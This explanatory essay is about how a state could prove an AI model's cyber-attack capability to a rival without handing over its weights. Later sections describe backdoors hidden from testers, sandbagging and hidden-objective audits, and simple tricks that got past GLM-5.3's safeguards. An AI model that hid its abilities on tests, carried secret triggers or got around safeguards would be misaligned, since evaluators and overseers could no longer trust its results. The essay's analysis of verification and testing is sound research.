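# Showing Rivals What an AI Can Do in Cyber Operations Without Handing Over Its Weights

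## What it means to show a rival an AI cyber capability

A cyber operation is an attempt to break into someone else's computers or networks to steal, spy or do damage. States run such operations routinely and almost always in secret. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, treats the shortage of expert staff as the main limit on what states have been able to achieve with them, and he expects artificial intelligence to ease it.

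Language models can already do a good part of the work unaided. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's tests, the two OpenAI models in the title broke in on every run they completed, and an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

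Everyone can read about those models because AISI chose to publish. A government with a comparable model might well keep it secret and still want to convince a rival that the model can do a certain thing, to deter the rival from attacking, or that it cannot, so that the rival feels no need to race. In both cases the government has to produce evidence that a suspicious rival would accept, without giving the model away. AI cyber capability is unusually hard to show in this way, partly because of what a model is and partly because of how attacks on computers work.

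### Why the weights have to stay secret

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. SecurityWeek quoted researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, as saying that some models have trillions of them. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights from theft, estimated that the largest models take up terabytes of storage, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold.

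Producing a model's weights costs far more than using a stolen copy. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief needs computing power to run the copy, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, the pattern of calculation into which the weights fit, but may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. The copy then runs without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, and the owner cannot recall it.

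Some companies deliberately publish their models' weights, which gives outsiders the same access that theft would. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model, and TechInformed reported that outside parties can now run it on their own machines.

An inspector can measure a missile without acquiring it, but an inspector who can read a model's weights freely can copy the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that access to weights can also reveal some of the methods that a developer used to make them.

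### Why an attack wears out when its owner shows it

Soviet and American forces displayed missiles throughout the Cold War without making them less effective. A cyberattack, however, depends on a flaw in the target's software or an overlooked way into its network, and an owner who learns of the opening can close it. The flaws attackers prize most are zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed. Deterrence works only if the other side has a fair idea of what would hit it, yet cyberattack capabilities "resist such demonstration", according to the summary of *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities* (Libicki, 2013). Max Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in kind as well as degree in how briefly they remain able to do harm.

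Researchers disagree about how long a cyber capability stays useful after it is revealed. Healey (2023), in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing*, thinks it decays more slowly than academics have claimed. His main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Developers needed two weeks to produce fixes, and nearly a year later roughly a quarter or more of downloads of the software still contained vulnerable versions. He also cites RAND research on 5.2 million attempts to exploit flaws, in which 66 percent of the exploits used flaws at least five years old.

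That evidence describes computers in general, and a rival state's most sensitive networks are not typical. Healey grants that "use it and lose it" holds best for narrow targets and that the best-resourced defenders patch quickly, though even they may need days or weeks to throw an intruder out. So a flaw that one state shows another probably stays useful for a good while against ordinary businesses, but for much less time against a military command. The state that shows the flaw still gives up some of its usefulness, most of all against the targets with the highest stakes.

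Some strategists have proposed accepting that loss deliberately. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, describes a state that privately tells its opponent about a flaw in the opponent's own systems. The opponent can then infer that the flaws the state has kept secret are at least as damaging, presumably because the state would not reveal its best one first.

A simulated network lets a model show its skill largely without revealing flaws in real systems. But the network runs real software, and if the model finds a new flaw in that software on the way to its goal, anyone who can read the full record of the attack learns about it too. So what the rival gets to see matters as much as what the model does.

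### The model, the system around it, and the state

An evaluation is a test in which someone runs a model on set tasks and scores it. The score does not depend on the model alone, though people often talk as if it did, and that mistake matters a great deal between rivals.

On its own, a model only turns text into text. To attack a network, it also needs agent software, which lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps, and a budget of computing power, which testers usually count in tokens. In an earlier study of attacks on two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off and no special skill required of the operator. AISI has described the general relationship as roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of the tokens adding about the same amount to the success rate.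 Hard tasks therefore become very expensive to test properly.

Elicitation means using prompting, tool-building and extra training to get a model's best performance in a test. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports from AISI's technical paper that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. AISI added that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human steering could improve the results.

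A state also has other resources, such as a stock of known flaws, spies, trained people who can take over when a model gets stuck, and perhaps several models. In this wide sense, AI cyber capability means what a state can do in cyber operations with its models, the software around them, its computing power and its people together. A test of one model at one budget measures a small part of that. What counts as fraud depends on whether a claim is about the model or the state. When a government claims that its model can break into a network, the claim is false if skilled hackers are secretly typing the commands. When it claims only that the state can break in, the hackers are part of the claimed capability.

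### "At least this" and "no more than this"

Suppose State A has a secret model and State B is its rival. They agree on a test in which A's system attacks, 20 times, a simulated network similar to Zero Energy. Each attack starts from a machine with access to the network but no password, and succeeds if the system gains administrator control over the network's most protected part. B assumes that A will cheat if it can, and A assumes that B wants the model's weights.

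A might say "our system succeeds at least 10 times". This is a lower-bound claim, meaning that a state or model can do at least a stated thing. Or A might say "we have no system that succeeds more than 10 times". This is an upper-bound claim, meaning that a state or model can do no more than a stated thing. The two claims need very different evidence, despite their similar wording.

A lower-bound claim, that a system can do at least a certain amount, requires only evidence of success. One genuine success establishes the simplest version, that the system can break in at all. For example, Kimi K3 got through a deliberately vulnerable 32-step network in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can. The claim remains true even if A owns a stronger system or could have done better with more tokens.

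The number 10 does bring in some statistics, because luck plays a part in each attempt. Take a system whose real chance of success is 30 percent. The number of successes in 20 independent attempts then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of 10 or more is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{20}\binom{20}{k}(0.3)^k(0.7)^{20-k}\approx 0.048.$$

If B watches a single batch of 20 attempts and sees 10 successes, it can fairly conclude that the real success rate is about 30 percent or higher, but not that it is 50 percent. A system with a 30 percent rate has a 4.8 percent chance of reaching 10 successes in one batch. If A runs 20 such batches in private and shows B only the best, the chance that at least one reaches 10 is $1-(1-0.048)^{20}$, or about 63 percent. B therefore has to know that the batch it sees is the only one, or that A could not choose which to show.

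A could also cheat more crudely by replaying a recording, bringing in human hackers, or learning the network's layout beforehand and training the model on it. An easy test would also mislead B, even if nobody cheated. On Zero Energy, AISI found that a misconfigured router had let the model reach protected machines without first taking over the outer ones, which gave it a better starting position than the designers had intended. The network also had no human defenders. A success proves that a system can do what the test required, which may be less than the test's description suggests.

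A's incentives reverse when it makes an upper-bound claim, because it now gains by doing badly. It can cap the budget, use clumsy agent software, train the model to fail at this kind of task, or test an old model instead of its better one. If B watches the model fail twenty times, any of these tactics could explain the failures as well as real weakness could. Low scores can mislead even when the tester is honest. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen et al., 2026) points out that many evaluations report results at a single tight budget, so a low score may come from the test setup. Its experiments covered up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including cybersecurity.

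To believe the claim, B needs evidence about everything else A might use, including other models, other budgets and software that A has not written yet. A's honesty would not be enough, because A may not know its own limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly.

Such a claim also goes out of date. In AISI's earlier study, which covered models released up to February 2026, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps of the simulated company attack. By April, AISI had seen Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, complete all 32 in three of ten attempts. A lower-bound claim stays true for much longer, since a state that could break into a given network in February can normally still break into an identical one in April.

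### Hashes, commitments, signatures and proofs

Cryptography offers a few tools against cheating of this kind.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file, so that nobody can find a different file with the same fingerprint. If A publishes the hash of its weights before the test, B can detect a later swap to another model, provided B can check which weights ran.

A commitment is a published value that binds someone to a secret they can reveal and have checked later. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes commitments as a way to identify data securely without revealing any of it. A hash of the secret often works as a commitment, but A has to mix in a long random number before hashing. Otherwise, if the secret is a score between 0 and 20, B can hash all 21 possibilities and see which one matches.

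A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. The signature shows who vouched for a statement, but the statement may still be false.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. In principle, A could use one to prove that "the model with this hash gave these answers to these questions" while keeping the weights secret.

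All four deal only with files and computations that A has presented. A hashed, signed and proven score for one model gives B no information about another model that A keeps elsewhere.

### Four tests for any method

Anything A might do to convince B can be judged on four points.

1. **What it proves.** A method may support a lower-bound claim, an upper-bound claim or neither. It may concern a model, a model with its software and budget, or a whole state, and its evidence holds for a particular date.

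2. **What it leaks.** The weights are the largest loss, but A may also give away its training methods, unpatched flaws, or the size and location of its data centres. B has secrets at risk too. Harack notes that a test of dangerous abilities may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a state which knows the questions can "teach to the test".

3. **Whom B must trust.** B will not take A's word, so something else has to carry the weight: a chip manufacturer, a neutral laboratory, a piece of mathematics. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* that techniques which rely on secure chips require trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer and in how they manage its keys. Harack doubts that current versions would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China.

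4. **What it costs.** Attacking the network is the cheap part. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, 20 attempts would come to about $3,400. Checking is where the money and time go. Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's calculations have historically run many orders of magnitude slower than the calculations themselves, though FAR.AI's account has that gap closing. For checking mechanisms in the hardware, the UN board found expert estimates that ran from tens of millions of dollars and two years, at the optimistic end, to "total impossibility".

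The simplest method is for A to tell B that it has the capability. President Biden did this when he said that the United States had significant cyber capability and that Vladimir Putin "knows it". Such a statement takes little effort and leaks nothing, but it persuades B only to the extent that B already trusts A. At the other extreme, A could hand over the weights. B could then run the 20 attempts itself, on a network it chose, without relying on A's account of them. But A would lose exclusive control of the model, and B still would not know whether A had kept a better one.

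## Why having the weights does not tell you what the model can do

With a full copy of State A's weights in hand, State B might hope to skip the 20 test attacks and find the answer by studying the file. The reasoning behind that hope has three steps:

1. The weights fix the model's outputs.
2. Offensive ability is a fact about those outputs.
3. So whoever holds the weights can determine the ability.

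The weights may determine a model's ability in the sense of fixing it, but it does not follow that someone who has them can determine it in the sense of finding it out. If it did, A and B would need no test, because an inspector they both trusted could study the file in a locked room, without ever running the model, and report how well it breaks into networks. A chess program's code fixes how well it plays, but programmers who can read every line still judge a new version by having it play thousands of games against the old one.

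### What the weights fix

Given a text, a language model uses its weights to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same weights, text, arithmetic and random choices always produce the same output.

The file leaves some choices to whoever runs the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, made several when it tested a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the testers rounded each weight to 8 bits instead of 16 because Z.ai seemed to do the same for its own users. They used Z.ai's recommended settings for choosing tokens and for how long the model may think. For mathematics tests, they also used a prompt written by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 percent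 lower without it.

Offensive ability also depends on the target, the tools and the token budget, none of which are in the weights file. During an attack, the model issues a command and the network's response becomes part of its next input, so these conditions affect which of the model's outputs matter.

Another obstacle is the number of possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive $100{,}000^{1000}=10^{5000}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens, and a single attack on Zero Energy can use tens of millions of tokens. The weights let B work out what the model does with one text at a time. But whether the model can break into well-defended networks depends on what it does across a vast number of long sequences, which B can only sample.

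Developers have the weights of their own models, but Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *Declare and Justify* that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, "and sometimes not even then". They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game".

### What B can read straight from the file

B can learn some things immediately from the file. It contains blocks of numbers with labelled dimensions, so B can count the weights and work out the architecture, including the number of layers and whether each token passes through the whole model or only some of its parts. B can then calculate how much memory the model needs and how much arithmetic each token takes, and so estimate what A pays to run it.

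The computing power that went into training is harder to estimate. For the main stage of training, a standard approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. The file gives $N$ but not $D$. A rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla puts the efficient choice at about 20 tokens per weight. For a model with a trillion weights that gives $6 \times 10^{12} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. But developers often depart from the rule. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight, so an inspector using the rule would have underestimated the training by a factor of more than 90.

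Even a perfect estimate of a model's size would be little help in judging how well it can hack, as two of Z.ai's models show. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that both use the same base model and that every improvement came from post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that this post-training was more reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

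GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known flaws, more than double its predecessor's result, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute later tested the model and also found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. An inspector who measured the size and architecture of the base model would have reported the same thing for both models. Comparing the two models' weights number by number would have shown that they differed, but not that the newer model was more than twice as good at writing attacks.

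Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's cyber ability "emergent". According to KrASIA, Z.ai says that it did not train a dedicated cybersecurity model and that the skill appeared as it gave the model longer and more varied software tasks. Z.ai had the weights, the training data and the training records. After seeing what the model could do, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

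### Predicting a score from the weights alone

For small networks, researchers have used the weights to learn more than size and architecture. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained 120,000 small image classifiers, each with about 5,000 weights, on four sets of pictures. They measured each network's accuracy by running it, then trained a second program to predict that accuracy from the weights. Simple statistics, such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer, were enough to account for more than 98 percent of the variation in accuracy ($R^2$ above 0.98). The predictor could also rank networks trained on other pictures by accuracy.

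Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) studied hundreds of larger networks that other people had trained and published. They could track how quality varied within a series of networks built to the same basic design, using the statistical distribution of the weights and no test data.

These successes don't carry over to a secret frontier model. The predictor learned from tens of thousands of networks whose accuracy the researchers had already measured. There are far fewer frontier models, their designs differ, and each is expensive to train and test. The small networks also differed mainly in how well they had been trained, because the researchers had varied settings such as the learning rate, and bad training leaves marks in the weights. Frontier developers all train competently. B wants to know which skills the model picked up, and nobody has shown that weight statistics reveal that.

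A could also tamper with the statistics without changing what the model does. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If $a$ is the weight going into such a unit and $b$ the weight coming out, then for any positive number $c$

$$b\cdot\max(0,\,a x)=\frac{b}{c}\cdot\max(0,\,c\,a x).$$

If a model multiplies its input by two weights, A can multiply one weight by a thousand and divide the other by a thousand without changing any output. The weights of large language models can be changed in similar ways. B has to expect such changes from A, whereas someone predicting a model's abilities from its weights would have no reason to expect them if nobody were trying to fool them.

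### What interpretability can read

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the calculations inside a model mean. The individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person could name, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. They then label each feature by looking at which texts activate it.

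*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with lists of up to 34 million features. Some features were directly relevant to hacking, including one that responded to code with security holes and another that responded to backdoors. The lists were far from complete. The model could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them. Anthropic said that finding the full set with this technique would take vastly more computing power than training the model took.

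A newer method, circuit tracing, follows how a model gets from a question to its answer. Researchers build a more readable substitute for parts of the model and graph which features influence which others on a single prompt. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, with a substitute containing 30 million features. They saw the model plan a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said that understanding the graph took a person a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

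GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, an attack on a single network, contained 73.1 million tokens. If only one in a hundred of those tokens needed explaining, and explaining 100 tokens took an hour, the work would take 7,310 hours, or more than three and a half years full-time.

Simpler methods sometimes do better on narrow questions. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind found that linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect one particular thing, were better than sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful intent in users' requests. But a probe can detect only what its makers had examples of, so a researcher who wants a probe for the ability to break into a hardened network first needs models known to have or lack that ability.

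In 2025 researchers could show that a large model represents a certain concept, or that it took a certain route to a certain answer, but they could not examine a model and predict that it would break into Zero Energy 14 times out of 20. Both the features and the graphs come from activations, the intermediate numbers that exist only while a model is processing text. In practice, most interpretability research on large models therefore involves watching the model run on texts that the researcher has picked.

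### When the owner has something to hide

A trained the model and, when claiming an upper bound on its abilities, has a reason to hide some of them. The discussion so far has left this out and assumed that the weights are only hard to interpret.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a tester could always find one. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse, and proved two theorems about testers with different amounts of access.

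One theorem covers a tester who can ask the model questions but cannot look inside. It holds for any classifier $h$ and uses digital signatures. The dishonest trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest:

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the answer the trainer wants} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature,}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

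The trainer can hide the signature in small changes to an ordinary input. A tester without the private key cannot forge a signature, and so cannot find an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ with any feasible number of queries. The proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist. It does not cover a tester who has the weights, who might notice the extra component.

The other theorem holds even when the tester sees the architecture, the weights and the training data, but it covers only training methods that use random features. In these methods, the trainer draws a layer of weights at random, leaves it fixed, and trains only what comes after it. A dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but draws the fixed weights from a distribution with a secret pattern in it. Distinguishing those weights from honestly random ones would require solving a problem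 that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. The pattern lets the trainer change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

GPT-6.2 Astra and its rivals do not belong to that narrow family, so the theorem does not prove that a language model could have an undetectable ability to hack. Changing one classification is also much simpler than carrying out an attack with dozens of steps. But the theorem does refute the general principle that someone with complete access can always find out what a model will do. Testing has the same limit as reading the weights, because a tester will not stumble on the trigger either. Claims that a model can do at least a certain amount still hold, since a secret trigger can hide an ability but cannot let a model break into a network that is beyond its abilities.

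Researchers have trained language models to do badly on tests on purpose, which they call sandbagging, and then tried to detect it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues (2025), including AISI researchers, had one team prepare five models, some of which concealed part of their ability, and a second team try to identify those. The second team could not do so reliably. Further training worked much better at revealing hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore it. But the same training sometimes improved models that were concealing nothing, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

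Investigators did better in an earlier contest at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Researchers trained a model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded by using interpretability, questioning the model and searching its training data. The team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and training data.

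Access to the weights helps, which is partly why *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that outside testers need to see a model's internal calculations to find suppressed abilities. But it helped the investigators because they could run the model, observe its internal calculations and train it further. B would have to do the same with A's model, and A, as a rival state, would have far more reason than a research team to hide what it had done to the model.

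### What US testers did with Chinese weights

Chinese companies have been publishing the weights of their best models, and the US government badly wants to know how good those models are at hacking. Its position is very close to B's after A hands over the file, except that the companies published their weights voluntarily. CAISI's job is hard because reading the weights is not enough to find out.

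CAISI runs the models to find out what they can do. In September 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models trailed the best US models by the widest margin in software engineering and cyber tasks. It later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and placed it below even older US models on cyber work. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the US frontier overall, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

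The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 describes the method in detail. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own rented servers. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it first reproduced some of the scores that Z.ai had published for science and mathematics questions. It then gave the model two main cyber tests:

- **ExploitBench** uses 41 flaws, all from after 2023, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen flags mark progress, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the share of flags captured.
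- **CTF-Archive** consists of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program. The score is the share solved.

| Model | Weights public? | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | yes | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yes | no score | 32 (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | no | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
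| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | no | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | no | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

CAISI also puts all its cyber results on one scale, where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task 20 percent of the time (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points higher would solve it about 71 percent of the time (odds of 10 to 4). CAISI used the same statistics to produce the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it ran on only some of the challenges. On this scale, GLM-5.2 scored level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

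Even with the weights and careful testing, estimates of what a model could do depended on the test. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 easily on ExploitBench and lost to it on CTF-Archive. AISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but only with the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench also differed between reports, at 24 percent in a joint assessment by the British and American testers and 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report.

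CAISI also did not do everything that having the weights allowed. It turned off the outer filters on the American models, but it did not test any model with its trained-in refusals removed. That probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's exploit score, because the model never refused in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks. Still, the scores cover only one set of conditions, and someone who trained the model further might get better results.

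*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests run before Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights. Not having the weights limited the testers, because they could run only the tests that Moonshot's hosting allowed. They could still run ExploitBench and the 32-step company attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench but never managed to run code of its choice on any of the 41 browser flaws, while the best models did so on 20 on average. It completed the company attack once, though someone who had seen only the browser results might well have guessed that it never could.

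Researchers were still testing GLM-5.3 months after Z.ai released its weights. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The paper's own tests, run at Anthropic, showed that the model could build complete working attacks without help and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured that gap using a combined index from the research group Epoch AI. The security firm Irregular ran 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Z.ai had reported that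 the model slightly outscored Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws. Anyone could have downloaded the weights and run the next test, and each test added something the others had missed.

Moonshot has since made a claim that is harder to check. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills, because it did not want to publish weights that would advance the frontier of cyber ability. Anyone with the weights can test how well the model hacks, but they cannot tell from the weights what data Moonshot left out. If Z.ai is right that GLM-5.3's hacking skill grew out of general software training, removing the cyber data may not remove the ability.

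### If the tools improve

A defender of the original argument could say that all this describes a young science as it is today. The weights do contain the model's part of the answer, and AI now does a growing share of research, so circuit tracing, which took hours of human work in 2025, may eventually take almost none.

Better interpretability tools will surely reveal more about what a model can do. They would help B most in confirming that the model has at least a certain ability, because finding one mechanism for building attacks would be evidence that the model can build them. To confirm that the model can do no more than A claims, B needs to know that nothing is missing. An explanation covering 99 percent of the model's calculations would not be enough if the remaining 1 percent held an ability that A had hidden. Interpretability methods would therefore have to become complete, and in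 2024 the best of them was far from it. "Scaling Monosemanticity" found features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model it studied could list them all.

There is also a theoretical obstacle. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a ReLU network over a whole range of inputs is NP-complete, so a method that was efficient in every case would also solve many problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. Real models may be easier to check than the worst case. But A chooses the model, and the theorem on random features shows that, for some kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient method will find. Better interpretability methods would not change this unless they also broke the cryptography that hides the backdoor.

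The optimists' view that a model's weights reveal its abilities is easy to test. A laboratory could download the next Chinese model on the day of its release, publish a prediction of its ExploitBench score based on the weights alone, and wait for CAISI to run the benchmark. If such predictions were regularly accurate to within a few points, even for models whose makers had tried to make the predictions fail, the optimists' view would be worth reconsidering. But B's inspector would still need access to the weights, which A is trying to keep secret, and the prediction would cover only the model, not the rest of A's cyber capability.

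## Vulnerabilities found by AI as proof of ability

State A can show State B something its model has produced without revealing the model itself. The most convincing output is a newly found zero-day vulnerability.

### Why a new flaw is good evidence

Checking a software flaw usually takes much less skill than finding one. A supplies a description and a proof of concept, a small file or program that triggers the flaw. B installs the same version of the software, runs the proof of concept and watches whether the software crashes or lets in someone it should keep out. B needs no contact with A's computers and does not have to trust A's account. A also cannot have made the test too easy, because somebody else wrote the software for another purpose.

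Old flaws in popular software are the most convincing proof, since many capable people have had the chance to find them. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw's age also rules out the possibility that A planted it in order to "discover" it later, because it was there long before such models existed. A could plant a newer flaw in a public project, much as a contributor to the compression tool xz added a backdoor in 2024 after spending about two years winning trust.

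Some discoveries are much harder to check, and a discovery convinces a rival quickly only if it comes with something the rival can run. In July 2026 Anthropic published several attacks that Mythos Preview had found on ciphers, the methods that scramble data. One breaks a weakened version of a cipher called LEA in under an hour on a desktop computer, so a sceptic can pick a random key and see whether the attack recovers it. Another breaks a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that has 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Nobody can carry out this attack, because it requires the encrypted versions of $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker, so people have to check the reasoning instead. Mythos Preview took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

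### Commit and reveal

If A publishes a flaw immediately, criminals can use it before anyone fixes it, but if A waits, someone else may publish first and A can no longer show that it already knew about the flaw. Commit and reveal lets A wait to publish and still prove that it knew about the flaw earlier.

Suppose that A's model finds a flaw in an invented mail program called PostRelay. A's report reads: "PostRelay 4.2, file queue.c, line 1187. A header longer than 4,096 bytes overwrites memory." A then takes these steps:

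1. It draws a random value $r$ of 256 bits, which takes 64 characters to write down.
2. It joins $r$ to the report $m$ and computes the hash $h = H(r \,\|\, m)$, where $\|$ means "followed by".
3. It publishes $h$, which looks like a meaningless string of characters.
4. It tells PostRelay's makers about the flaw and gives them time to fix it.
5. It publishes $r$ and $m$. B joins them, computes the hash and compares the result with $h$. B then installs PostRelay 4.2 and tests whether the flaw is real.

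If the hashes match, A must have had that exact report when it published $h$, because nobody can find a different text with the same hash.

As with a committed test score, the random value $r$ stops B from guessing the secret. If PostRelay has a million lines of code, and a short report in a fixed format names one line and one of 30 common kinds of flaw, there are 30 million possible reports. A laptop can hash more than a million short texts a second, so without $r$, B could find the right report in under a minute and learn of an unfixed flaw. With $r$, B would have to try up to $2^{256}$ values for each possible report, which no computer could do.

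The hash carries no date. A could wait until a stranger publishes the PostRelay flaw in June, write its own report the next day, and post the hash on its website with a date in March. The report would still match the hash. An independent timestamp prevents this. A can send $h$ to a service that signs it together with the current time, or publish it in a newspaper. When B is the only audience, A can send $h$ to B, which then relies on its own records. The timestamp shows that A had the report by that date.

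A can also cheat by guessing. It could commit to a thousand speculative reports and reveal only the three that turned out to be right. So B should count every hash that A has committed to and ask what happened to the report behind each one.

### Anthropic's ledger

The largest public use of this method is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Launched on 7 April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic did not release the model to the general public. It also used the model to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and had covered more than 1,000 projects by May. In October it merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

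Only the open-source findings appear in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of commitments covering Mythos Preview and the company's other models. On 2 November 2026 it held 7,349 SHA-3-512 hashes, which are 512-bit fingerprints, according to Anthropic (2026). Before Anthropic has told the people who maintain a project's code, an entry shows only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has sent them the report, the entry also shows a status and severity ratings. When the period for fixing the flaw privately ends, Anthropic publishes the project's name, the type of flaw and, in most cases, the full text behind the hash. One flaw now public, in the encryption library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

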